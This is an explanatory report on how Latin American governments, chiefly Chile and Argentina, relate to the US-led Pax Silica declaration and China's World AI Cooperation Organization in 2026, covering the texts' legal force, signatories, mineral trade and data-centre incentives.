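# Latin America between Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026

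## What the two initiatives are and what a signature commits a country to

In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, an international initiative to secure the supply chains behind artificial intelligence (AI), from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 as an intergovernmental organization for cooperation on AI and its governance, and hosts it in Shanghai.

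In June 2026, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative by signing its declaration. On 16 July, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Most other governments in the region signed neither.

Latin America has a stake in both initiatives. AI companies need compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run their systems. Compute requires electricity and critical minerals, which are minerals such as lithium, copper and rare earths that industry needs and whose supply is prone to disruption. The region is rich in several of these minerals but makes none of the most advanced chips.

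Until at least November 2026, neither text placed a treaty obligation on any of the nine countries. The Pax Silica Declaration has no legal force. The WAICO agreement is a treaty, but it binds a state only after ratification, the domestic approval that turns a signature into an obligation, and the first country to ratify was China, in November 2026. The texts therefore give less support than the signing ceremonies do to the idea that the nine countries were picking a side.

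### Pax Silica from the launch to the June summit

The US State Department convened the first Pax Silica summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the mineral used to make silicon. *Pax Silica timeline* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, lists seven countries that signed at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures on technology, lists nine in the heading of its entry on the launch, adding the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates signed only in January 2026, and the Netherlands joined as a partner without signing. Membership counts have differed since, depending on whether they include partners, observers and the European Union.

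Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the initiative. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes its purpose as developing supply chains for AI, chips, critical minerals and energy that depend less on China. ITIF describes the aim more generally as reducing dependence on vulnerable supply chains, producing more in trusted places, and increasing investment and trade among the participants.

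In the first half of 2026, Qatar, India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway also signed. The first Latin American countries signed at the second summit, held at the US Institute of Peace in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Representatives of 35 countries and regions took part, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The European Commission also signed for the EU that week. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the step as a way to strengthen silicon supply chains and create openings for European business.

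Members negotiate separately what they will do after signing, and the Philippines was an early example. It signed in April 2026, with a plan for an industrial zone of about 4,000 acres at New Clark City, on Luzon. In May Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency responsible for the site, said that the United States had asked for US law to apply in the zone and for US personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied that the United States had sought immunity. The Declaration contains nothing about zones or jurisdiction, and the Philippines stayed in the initiative after refusing.

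### What the Declaration contains

In the two-page *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage", "support", "seek" and "intend", but they never agree that they "shall" do something, as parties to a treaty would. The text provides for no secretariat, budget, vote or dispute procedure, and it has no clause on ratification or withdrawal.

Much of it concerns joint business. Signatories encourage partnerships in software, frontier AI models, network infrastructure, compute, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, logistics, mineral refining and processing, and energy. They want private companies to do most of the work. Refining and processing interest mineral exporters, many of which would like to sell something more valuable than ore, but no clause requires minerals to be refined in the country where they are mined.

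The text comes closest to promising a benefit when it says signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from chips to finished applications. It specifies no quantity, price or date. But at the June summit, Helberg said Washington was taking a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing its most advanced models because of the risk of attacks on friendly countries (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). A signatory may therefore find data centres and ordinary commercial AI easier to obtain than the newest models.

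Any concession a Latin American government makes by signing is in the sentences on economic security. Signatories hold that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies" and finding suppliers committed to fair market practices. They favour coordination against industrial overcapacity and dumping (selling exports below cost or below the home price). They intend to strengthen investment security, which in practice usually means screening foreign purchases of sensitive companies and infrastructure. They recognize the importance of cooperating to protect critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". They also seek to build "trusted information networks", such as fibre-optic cables and data centres.

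The text does not name China, but overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices" are standing American complaints about Chinese industrial policy, and most signatories must have understood that Washington meant China.

Each of these sentences also leaves governments room not to act. Governments are to cooperate on enforcing "our respective policies", so a country with no policy on Chinese telecoms equipment has nothing to enforce. They are to take joint measures against non-market practices "as appropriate". If a signatory let a Chinese company build a data centre, that would fit poorly with the aim of trusted networks, but the text doesn't define "trusted", name a body to apply a definition or set a penalty. Washington could cite the signature in an argument with that government but could not use it to force a change.

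Digital Policy Alert files the Declaration under "export licensing requirement", a label that is easy to misread because the text contains no licensing rule. The closest passage is about enforcing respective policies to protect sensitive technologies. A government could act on it by helping the United States stop the re-export of restricted chips, but it can decide for itself whether to do so.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay for the policy institute ORF America, Bean supports the initiative but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that its membership is inconsistent, with Canada and Mexico left out. The lack of binding obligations may even make signing more attractive to a small or cautious government. Any disadvantage would be political, and would depend on what Washington later asks for and how Beijing takes the signature.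 Signing becomes alignment, meaning siding with one great power and losing options with its rival, only when the government later turns something down.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

Governments signed a second text at the June summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, or AI Opportunity Statement. Some accounts, including MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), also call it a declaration, and it is easy to confuse with the Declaration itself. Both texts cover minerals, energy, chips and trusted partners, but each adds different material.

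The Statement adds a regulatory aim, to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and scale AI systems. Signatories also plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. The remaining aims concern private capital for cross-border venture investment, new data centres, wider access to compute, and trusted AI models, both open and closed.

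Signatories of the Statement support policies that advance innovation. The text neither mentions strict regulation nor rules it out, so it is milder than MLex's summary, which describes a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A country with an AI bill before its legislature could sign and still pass the bill, though companies and US officials would probably quote the Statement during the debate.

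The *Pax Silica Declaration* says nothing about how a country should regulate AI. That may be one reason the EU, which has the most detailed AI law of any large economy, could sign it. The Statement leaves out the Declaration's defensive material on dumping, overcapacity, excessive dependencies and undue foreign control. Some governments evidently wanted the language on AI business without the language on economic security. ITIF counts 35 signatories to the Statement and 25 to the Declaration by August 2026, so at least ten signed only the Statement. Readers of the summit coverage could easily have mistaken the 35 for the membership of Pax Silica.

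### WAICO from proposal to treaty

China's Premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organization for AI cooperation at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China's Premier Li Proposes Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2025). The proposal followed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping put forward in 2023. The organization did not yet have a published charter. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

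Just under a year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes the organization as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xi announced the organization the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called it an answer to the call of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

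UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said every nation needs a seat at the table. His presence lent the event some of the UN's standing, but WAICO is not a UN agency. The UN's own work on AI includes an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the panel has 40 members from all five UN regions and presented its first annual report in 2026.

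The fullest description of what the organization will do comes from Chinese state television. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) puts capacity building first: policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research to make AI technology and services easier for developing countries to obtain. The organization is also meant to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, encourage open-source development, and support the UN's existing commitments on digital policy and sustainable development. The list omits ethical guidelines, which Ma had placed at the start of the agenda in 2025. Between the proposal and the signing, the emphasis seems to have shifted from writing rules to providing services, which is probably what most signatories wanted.

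WAICO's work on technical standards deserves more attention than the Chinese summaries give it. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a grouping of communications authorities from post-Soviet states, has six members among WAICO's founders. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonizing technical standards and ensuring that systems work together first among WAICO's main functions. If WAICO's members wrote their standards around Chinese products, buying American ones could become more expensive for them, even with no rule against it. This has not happened so far.

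### What the WAICO agreement settles, and for whom

According to CCTV News, the agreement has provisions on purposes, principles, functions, organizational structure, decision-making and membership. Neither CCTV's report nor the statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes these provisions in detail. Both leave out which organs the organization will have, whether they will decide by majority or consensus, what members will pay, how many ratifications are needed to bring the agreement into force, and how a member can leave.

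A small member's influence depends on these provisions. CCTV News reports that members will act on the principles of sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation, but these need not mean one vote for each country. The UN Charter also rests on sovereign equality, and it gives five states a veto in the Security Council. Money could matter as much as votes. If China pays for most of the training and most of the staff, it will have a large say in the programme under any voting rule.

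It is clearer what the agreement does not do. CCTV News, citing informed sources, calls WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation. It reports that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and will not place "unnecessary" constraints on national AI development, which leaves room for constraints that the members consider necessary. Still, the assurance seems deliberate, aimed at governments that buy American technology and plan to keep buying it.

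The July ceremony was a first step for the four Latin American founding signatories. Under a general rule of international law, set out in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This rule would probably forbid little in the case of an organization for training and technical cooperation. A signatory that changes its mind can decline to ratify, and the duty ends once it makes clear that it will not become a party.

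China completed the second step on 6 November 2026, when the Standing Committee of its legislature, the National People's Congress, voted to ratify the agreement (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). The decision is one sentence long and contains no reservation (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). China was the first country to ratify, Brasil de Fato reported three days later (*China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). At that time, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still described the organization as in preparation and said that China would work to bring it into actual operation (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). So almost four months after the ceremony, WAICO had members and a seat but was not yet operating.

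### The two texts side by side

The table sets the Declaration against what official Chinese accounts disclose of the WAICO agreement.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political declaration without legal force; signature is the only step | Treaty that founds an international organization; binds a state after ratification |
| Duties | Shared aims: fewer "excessive dependencies", investment security, trusted networks, cooperation on enforcing national policies | Cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter; no "unnecessary" constraints on national AI development, according to CCTV News |
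| Benefits offered | An endeavour to give trusted partners access to AI technology; business partnerships | Training, technical cooperation, joint research, matching of suppliers with users, open-source development |
| Organs and money | None in the text; the US State Department convenes the summits | Provisions on structure and decision-making exist; official summaries omit their content and do not mention funding |
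| Exit | No clause, and no legal tie to undo | Absent from official summaries; before ratification a signatory can decline to go further |
| Bar on joining the other | None | None, according to CCTV News |

The last row matters most for Latin America. A government could sign both texts without breaking either, as Kazakhstan has done. Pressure to choose between them comes from outside the documents, for example from a draft US letter.

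The row on benefits may explain why the two initiatives attracted different governments. Pax Silica is mainly useful to countries that can contribute something to a supply chain, such as ore, electricity, a port or a chip-packaging plant. WAICO offers training and access without requiring such a contribution, and it is open to governments that Washington would not accept as trusted partners. WAICO was therefore the only realistic option for Cuba and Venezuela, while Brazil and Chile had more choice.

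### Who has signed

Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the June summit. It is uncertain whether Paraguay also signed. Some lists of members include it and date its signature to the same summit. The State Department published a list on 26 June, and MLex and Digital Policy Alert counted ten new countries. Jewish Insider, reporting the department's announcement of the day before, counted nine new parties.

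Paraguay's signature is plausible but unconfirmed, and these totals do not settle the question. Besides the five Latin American countries, the other reported signatories that week are Germany, Greece, Portugal and Kazakhstan, which makes nine countries, plus the EU. The tenth could be Paraguay, the EU or Estonia, an observer that by some accounts also signed. Taken literally, "ten new countries" favours Paraguay over the EU, which is not a country, but news summaries often ignore that distinction.

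The latest dated total for the Declaration is ITIF's count of 25 signatories in August 2026. Fourteen countries had signed before the June round, nine more signed in that round, not counting Paraguay, and Italy signed at the end of July. That makes 24, and the twenty-fifth could be either the EU or Paraguay. Bean counts 24 countries and adds the EU and Taiwan, though other lists include Taiwan only as an observer.

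WAICO's members are easier to count, although its officials name only some of them. Twenty-nine countries, including China, became founding signatories at the July ceremony. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, drawing on Reuters, lists Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia among them. Nicaragua is the fourth Latin American country in the group. Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, attended the ceremony for Brazil, as a photograph in Brasil de Fato shows.

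Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Dominica, a small Caribbean island state distinct from the Dominican Republic, brought the number of WAICO signatories in Latin America and the Caribbean to at least five and the overall total to 37. By 9 November the total had reached 38, according to Guo, whom 曹 and 孙 quote. He called all 38 "founding members", so Beijing also applies the title to countries that signed after the ceremony.

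## Chile: copper, lithium and a disputed cable to China

Chile mines more copper than any other country and is among the three largest producers of lithium. China buys most of its exports of both. Chile nevertheless signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which calls for reducing "excessive dependencies", on 26 June 2026. The signature mostly formalized a shift toward Washington that President José Antonio Kast had begun within a day of taking office in March.

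### The signature and the reasons for it

Chile's ambassador to the United States signed for the government, according to *Conscious Dependence* (2026), an analysis by AthenaLab, a security think tank in Santiago. Chile also joined the AI Opportunity Statement, so it accepted both the language on economic security and the language on pro-growth regulation.

The government has explained its foreign policy in broad terms. On 4 June, three weeks before the signature, Foreign Minister Francisco Pérez Mackenna named security, trust and growth as his priorities at a seminar held by CLAPES UC (2026), a research centre at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. The foreign ministry gives the same priorities in its account of its work, and describes tension between the main powers and competition for critical minerals (Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores, 2026).

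Pérez Mackenna was more direct in a television interview in July. He said the United States was "probably, from a strategic standpoint, our main partner" and called China a "tremendous partner" too. Andrés Villar, a former director of strategic planning at the ministry, quotes the interview in Americas Quarterly's *How Chile Can Turn U.S.-China Rivalry into Negotiating Power* and reports that the remarks shook Santiago's diplomatic circles.

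AthenaLab suggests a more specific motive, though only as an assumption: Chile hoped for more reliable access to the most advanced AI. The dates make this doubtful. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, on national security grounds. The order made no exception for allies, and Washington did not lift it until 1 July. AthenaLab dates the order to a few days after Chile signed and treats it as an early disappointment for a new member, but Chile signed two weeks into the suspension. Its government may have wanted a say in how Washington handles such suspensions, but it could hardly have believed that signing guaranteed access.

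### What Chile sells and what it wants

Chile mines a little under a quarter of the world's copper and about a fifth of its lithium. Data centres use copper in their wiring, transformers and cooling equipment, and lithium in their backup batteries. Metals Mine's *United States, Chile sign pact on critical minerals, rare earths* ranks Chile first in copper output and third in lithium, and Villar says it has the world's largest lithium reserves.

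China takes 53% of Chile's copper exports and 70% of its lithium exports, by Villar's figures. Across all goods, China has recently bought well over a third of Chile's exports, and the United States about a sixth. Villar writes that no other Latin American country sends a larger share of its exports to China. Two-way trade exceeds $58.7 billion, according to *Chile y China* (Reyes Matta, 2026). The United States could not soon buy as much as China does, even if both governments wanted it to, because much of the industry that turns copper and lithium into finished products is in China.

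Much of the mineral output Chile ships to China goes on to other markets, including Japan, after Chinese companies have processed it. Chile would like to do more of that processing itself. Boric's government, which preceded Kast's, tried to attract lithium processing, but Chinese companies abandoned their projects in May 2025 (Phenomenal World, 2025). The refining partnerships that the Declaration encourages could therefore help fill a gap in Chile's economy that China had failed to fill. AthenaLab sees a second opportunity in data centres, which Chile could host on clean electricity and so become more than a supplier of raw materials.

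The government also wants lower US tariffs. Chilean officials had sent Washington a list of products they wanted exempted from a 12.5% tariff, and in August they were waiting for an answer, according to Alonso (2026), in *Lo que ha pedido Estados Unidos a Chile*. The United States had asked for access to critical minerals, stronger protection of intellectual property and a system for screening foreign investment. Two of those three requests overlap with the Declaration's aims, and Washington made them while it could still withhold the tariff exemptions.

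### The cable, the visas and the new government

A dispute over a fibre-optic cable under the Pacific made Chile's position an urgent problem. Early in 2026, President Gabriel Boric's government was considering a link between the Valparaíso region and Hong Kong involving the state-owned company China Mobile. Such cables carry nearly all data between continents, and Washington argues that a Chinese operator could let Beijing intercept or cut off traffic.

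In February the United States responded to the proposed cable by imposing visa restrictions on Juan Carlos Muñoz, the minister of transport and telecommunications, and two other officials, accusing them of undermining regional security. Chile was still evaluating the project at the time, according to *China in Latin America* (Wright-Lee, 2026). Villar mentions similar earlier disputes over a satellite ground station and a passport tender.

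That month the United States also hosted a summit on critical minerals, where it reached agreements with Argentina, Ecuador, Mexico, Paraguay and Peru. Chile, the region's most important copper producer, was not among them.

Kast took office on 11 March. The United States sent Christopher Landau, its deputy secretary of state, to the inauguration, and China sent Ni Hong as Xi Jinping's special envoy. The Rio Times' *Latin American Pulse for Wednesday, March 11, 2026* (2026) called the cable the new president's first binary choice in foreign policy, although it also listed a third option, renegotiating to buy time.

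Chile and the United States moved faster on minerals, signing a joint declaration on 12 March that set up consultations on critical minerals and rare earths. According to DLA Piper's *US and Chile sign joint declaration on critical minerals* (2026), the declaration is meant to help secure supply chains and support Kast's plans to attract foreign investment in mining. Pitts (2026), writing in the mining trade press, describes it as a diplomatic framework without immediate supply contracts.

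On 20 April Chilean ministers and senior US officials met in Santiago to sign agreements on mining and security, which The Rio Times (2026) called the first practical result of the March talks. Under the security agreement, the United States promised $1 million in training, equipment and technical help, along with FBI support for Chile's Investigations Police, the Miami Herald (2026) reported.

These texts are separate from a fuller memorandum on critical minerals, which the two governments were still negotiating in October. The memorandum is the most likely to contain terms on prices, buyers or processing. When Chile signed the Pax Silica Declaration, it therefore had an agreed channel for discussing minerals with Washington but had not settled the questions that matter most to its mining companies.

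The cable's fate is less clear. Maniel Reyes Jara, an engineer who opposes the turn to Washington, argues in a newspaper column that the Humboldt cable, a transpacific project with Google, displaced the original plan. Reyes Jara treats this as an example of US security priorities narrowing Chile's options. But Humboldt was under way by 2025, before the visa dispute, so its progress does not show that Kast rejected the Hong Kong route. Villar, writing in July, says US pressure over the cable had begun only weeks earlier. This suggests that the issue continued after Boric left office, although the only episode Villar dates is from February.

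### What Chile kept with China

Chile's main commercial ties with China, the largest of which is mineral exports, remained after the signature. But in February 2026 the Chinese company Tianqi Lithium announced plans to sell part of its 21.9% stake in SQM, Chile's largest lithium producer. Tianqi had just failed in Chile's supreme court to block SQM's partnership with Codelco, the state copper company. The planned sale seems to have come from that shareholder dispute. It was not an effect of Pax Silica, because Tianqi announced it under Boric, before the signature.

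Chinese companies are also deeply involved in electricity and construction. State Grid, a Chinese state company, bought the distributors Chilquinta in 2020 and CGE in 2021, which made it the dominant owner of the networks that deliver power to Chilean homes. In February 2026 a consortium of Chinese railway builders had a contract worth about $180 million for two hospitals, and another Chinese state company won a reservoir project worth about $158 million. A strict reading of "undue access, influence, or control" over critical infrastructure might cover purchases and contracts like these, but Chile has signed nothing that obliges it to adopt that reading.

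Chile already mixed American and Chinese technology in cloud computing. Its National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads Latam-GPT, a language model for the region. Latin American institutions control the model's training data, evaluation and development plans. In 2025, the project used cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft alongside cloud services and data centres from Huawei, the Chinese company that Washington has spent years trying to keep out of its allies' networks. *Latin America's Opportunity in the AI Race*, an Americas Quarterly article by the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, presents this as a working example of digital non-alignment. The project is also a likely source of friction. A government that took the Declaration's language on trusted networks seriously might start with a publicly backed AI project, because changing its supplier is easier than selling off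 an electricity grid.

Beijing does not appear to have punished Chile for signing. It responded much more harshly to Panama earlier in the year, but a Hong Kong company had lost two ports there, whereas Chile took nothing from a Chinese owner. China also needs Chile's copper. Villar points out that China never stopped buying Australian iron ore during their 2020 trade dispute, and concludes that dependence gives Chile leverage as well as exposure.

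The Australian case is less comforting for Chile's other exporters, because China did restrict Australian barley, wine and coal. Chilean growers send most of their exported cherries to China, which could do without cherries far more easily than copper.

### The argument at home

In May, AthenaLab recommended that Chile join Pax Silica. Chile was then supplying inputs for AI but had no part in the stages where most of the value lies. In its July analysis, AthenaLab still calls membership a valuable step but asks what Chile gets in return. It wants Pax Silica to adopt continuity clauses and advance notice of suspensions, and Chile to negotiate its own guarantees with Washington, including deadlines and a way to complain. The requests are sensible, but Chile has less bargaining power now that it has signed. The minerals memorandum gives Chile a better opportunity to press these requests.

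The same analysis argues against automatically excluding Chinese AI. On 30 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. It performed nearly as well as the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. If such models stay close to the frontier, privileged access to American ones is worth less. But a downloaded model still needs chips to run on, and the United States and its partners control the best ones.

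Critics worry more about autonomy. Reyes Jara fears a Chile that sells in bulk to China and depends on the United States for ownership and strategy, while processing little at home. Fernando Reyes Matta, of Andrés Bello University's centre for Latin American studies on China, had argued more gently in April for a strategic relationship with Beijing that avoids friction with Washington. Villar, whose position is similar to Reyes Matta's, would have Chile present itself as a reliable Western partner, protect its Asian trade and look for new partners in India, the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

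In September, Congress fought over a different text, the joint declaration of the Shield of the Americas. Chile moved from observer to full member of this US-led security coalition on 22 September. The government presented it as a voluntary framework against organized crime, but CNN Chile's *Control de inversiones, minerales críticos e infraestructura digital* (2026) pointed out that the declaration puts economics first among its three pillars. Signatories intend to explore investment screening, protect mineral supply chains and promote rules for trusted suppliers of digital infrastructure, though the text sets no deadlines or sums. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio also undercut the Chilean account, saying that the alliance was not only about transnational crime and urging members to vote together in international forums, according to 24 Horas' *Tierras raras y "una sola voz"* (2026).

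Pérez Mackenna defended the accession before the Chamber of Deputies as a non-binding political declaration. El Mostrador's *Después de la interpelación, la pregunta sigue sin respuesta* (2026) reported that deputies asked the government for more information and that the dispute reached the comptroller general, who reviews the legality of government acts. In the Senate, the Socialist Juan Luis Castro complained that the government had decided on a political and economic alignment without Congress. His objection applies equally to the Pax Silica Declaration, which also needed no vote in Congress.

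In early October the Chamber passed a resolution on the minerals talks by 71 votes to 57, with eight abstentions. Deputies asked the government not to accept regulated prices or limits on sales to other countries, China in particular, according to *Piden al gobierno chileno proteger la soberanía en trato con EEUU* (Esquivel Sarría, 2026), a report from Cuba's state news agency. The Chilean outlet BioBioChile also covered the vote in *Cámara pide al Ejecutivo no comprometer soberanía en negociación con EEUU* (2026). Washington had already proposed price floors for critical minerals at its February summit. Deputies also asked that any memorandum include technology transfer, local content rules and reinvestment of profits in research with Chilean suppliers and universities. The resolution does not bind Kast, but it signals to Washington that a majority in the lower house would oppose a deal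 restricting sales to China.

### Whether the signature changed policy

The change of government explains Chile's closer cooperation with Washington better than its signing of Pax Silica does. Washington and Santiago opened their minerals talks on Kast's second day in office, more than three months before the June summit, and security cooperation followed in April. Both would probably have gone ahead even if Chile had stayed out of Pax Silica. Kast's government also kept some regional options open by signing a joint declaration with Argentina, Bolivia and Peru in August, promoting the four countries as suppliers of copper, lithium and rare earths, according to Cooperativa's *Chile, Argentina, Bolivia y Perú firmaron declaración conjunta sobre minerales críticos* (2026).

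Chile's signature has not clearly led to any project, investment or shift in exports. The June summit produced a pilot scheme for tracing semiconductors in Panama and a training programme with Stanford University that was not specific to Chile. Six weeks after signing, Chile was still negotiating over the US tariff. Supporters cannot yet point to a return, but new mines and refineries take years to build, so the lack of new ones by autumn is weak evidence about the long run.

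The signature could still matter for investment screening. Villar describes growing agreement among Chilean policymakers that the country needs a clear and limited screening mechanism for its own reasons, and US officials have asked for one. Unlike the Declaration, a screening law would give the government a legal way to refuse the next Chinese cable or purchase in the electricity sector. As of September, Chile had committed only to exploring the idea.

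## Argentina: a close US ally that still needs China

Argentina's government has been more open than Chile's about siding with the United States. After signing a trade agreement with Washington in February 2026, Foreign Minister Pablo Quirno said the agreement came from a political choice to "align ourselves with the top world power", according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina-US deal*. Joining Pax Silica four months later was an easy next step for President Javier Milei.

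Argentina's trade with China nevertheless grew in 2025. Chinese companies own all or part of several of its lithium operations, and its central bank still owed Beijing about $5 billion at the end of that year.

### The signature and how the government presented it

Quirno announced on 24 June that Argentina would join Pax Silica that week. The next day Alejandro Oxenford, the ambassador in Washington, signed the AI Opportunity Statement, according to Canal-AR's *Argentina se suma a Pax Silica*.

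The exact day Argentina signed the Pax Silica Declaration is less certain. El Ciudadano's *Otra más* (2026) gave 26 June as the expected signing date, while an opposition deputy later said it was signed on 24 June. Much of the Argentine debate conflates the Declaration with the Statement, and some of it treats the Statement as the act of joining.

Quirno said Argentina would establish itself as a reliable supplier of the minerals that AI needs and as a "relevant actor" in technology. El Litoral's *Qué es Pax Silica, el acuerdo sobre minerales críticos que Argentina firmó* (2026) reported that he also linked the decision to a February minerals agreement. The embassy stressed regulation that favours innovation and investment. Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, spoke of a "great convergence of values" between the two governments, according to *EE.UU. destacó la alianza estratégica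 con la Argentina* (Idiart, 2026).

The February agreement probably matters more to mining companies than the June signature. Argentina and the United States signed it on 4 February, according to *Argentina signs critical minerals deal with US, foreign ministry says* (Miller and O'Boyle, 2026). Both governments are to support mining and processing projects with grants, guarantees, loans and equity. They also plan reference prices to protect producers from what they regard as unfair competition, and Argentina is to tell Washington early about tenders and projects of interest. The Declaration contains nothing as specific as this early notice.

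### Lithium, copper and energy

Argentina is among the world's five largest lithium producers, extracting the metal from salt flats in the north-western provinces of Jujuy, Salta and Catamarca. Copper is a longer-term prospect. The country has several very large deposits along the Andes but has had no major mine in production since Alumbrera closed in 2018. Argentina also has uranium and silver, and oil and gas from Vaca Muerta, a shale formation in Patagonia, could fuel power stations for data centres.

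Argentina's mining exports rose nearly 30% in 2025 to a record $6.04 billion and could exceed $25 billion a year over the next decade, according to a joint statement by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and AmCham Argentina, which represents American business in the country. Mining still brings in about 7% of Argentina's export earnings, and most of that comes from gold, which has little to do with AI. Much of what Argentina brings to Pax Silica therefore consists of minerals it has not yet mined.

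Article 124 of the constitution gives the provinces, not the national government, original ownership of these minerals, and provincial governments grant the mining concessions. A governor who wants jobs and royalties may therefore welcome a Chinese company even if Milei signs a declaration in Washington.

### Data centres: announcements and letters of intent

The largest AI project is Stargate Argentina, a data centre planned for Patagonia. The US company OpenAI and the Argentine energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent in October 2025. The government put the investment at $25 billion, but OpenAI did not plan to spend any of its own money, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025).

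Sur Energy was to lead the consortium, and OpenAI was expected to be a main buyer of the computing capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Argentina poised to host Latin America’s first Stargate AI project*. A promise to buy capacity can help a developer borrow, but a letter of intent to explore a project is weaker than a purchase contract. At that stage, Stargate Argentina had been announced but was neither financed nor under construction. OpenAI's *Argentina’s AI opportunity* (2025) said only that the country had "great potential" to host the project.

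In December 2024, Milei's government announced a nuclear plan that included small reactors, partly to supply the electricity AI companies want. The plan covered future power supply but no data centre. After the Pax Silica signing, Perfil's *Pax Sílica* (2026) reported growing doubts about the future of a national reactor project, though the Declaration does not require Argentina to abandon one.

Argentina has attracted American interest as a site for AI infrastructure. *The United States, Argentina, and Seizing the Moment for American AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the United States should export its AI technology to allies and that Argentina is well placed to host it. In April 2026 Milei met the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Milei then wrote in the Financial Times that he had sent Congress a bill creating a legal category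 for "non-human" corporations, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026). But a data centre on the scale of Stargate would require investors to commit billions of dollars for decades in a country that has defaulted repeatedly. The government is trying to address that problem mainly through a tax regime.

### RIGI and the Super RIGI

The Incentive Regime for Large Investments (RIGI, from its Spanish name) is part of the *Ley de Bases y Puntos de Partida*, the reform law that Argentina's Congress passed in 2024. It offers lower taxes, access to foreign currency and a guarantee that the rules will stay the same for 30 years. The guarantee may be the most valuable of these to investors who remember earlier governments changing export taxes and currency controls at short notice. In its statement on the February minerals agreement, the U.S. Chamber of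 Commerce counted 12 approved projects worth more than $26 billion, most of them in mining and energy.

In May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill to create a second regime, the Super RIGI, for industries that barely exist in Argentina, such as very large AI data centres. It would be a separate law alongside RIGI.

| | RIGI | Super RIGI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment | $200 million in most cases | $1 billion |
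| Income tax | 25% | 15% |
| Depreciation | Equipment over as little as two years; infrastructure over 60% of its useful life | 60% in the first year, 20% in each of the next two |
| Export duties | Exempt after three years, or two for strategic export projects | Exempt from the first day |
| Legal status | In force since 2024 | Passed by the lower house in June 2026; still in Senate committees in early September |

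The bill's tax, depreciation and investment figures come from El Litoral's *El Senado busca el dictamen del super-Rigi* (2026). Its export terms come from Universidad Austral's *Mega AI data centers* (2026), which describes the version the government submitted.

The depreciation rule suits data centres particularly well. A company that spent $1 billion on eligible assets could deduct $600 million from its taxable profits in the first year and the rest over the next two. Few data centres earn that much so early, but the bill also lets companies carry losses forward without a time limit, so the deduction would not be lost. Export duties matter less to a data centre than to a mine, unless the final law treats computing sold abroad as a taxable export.

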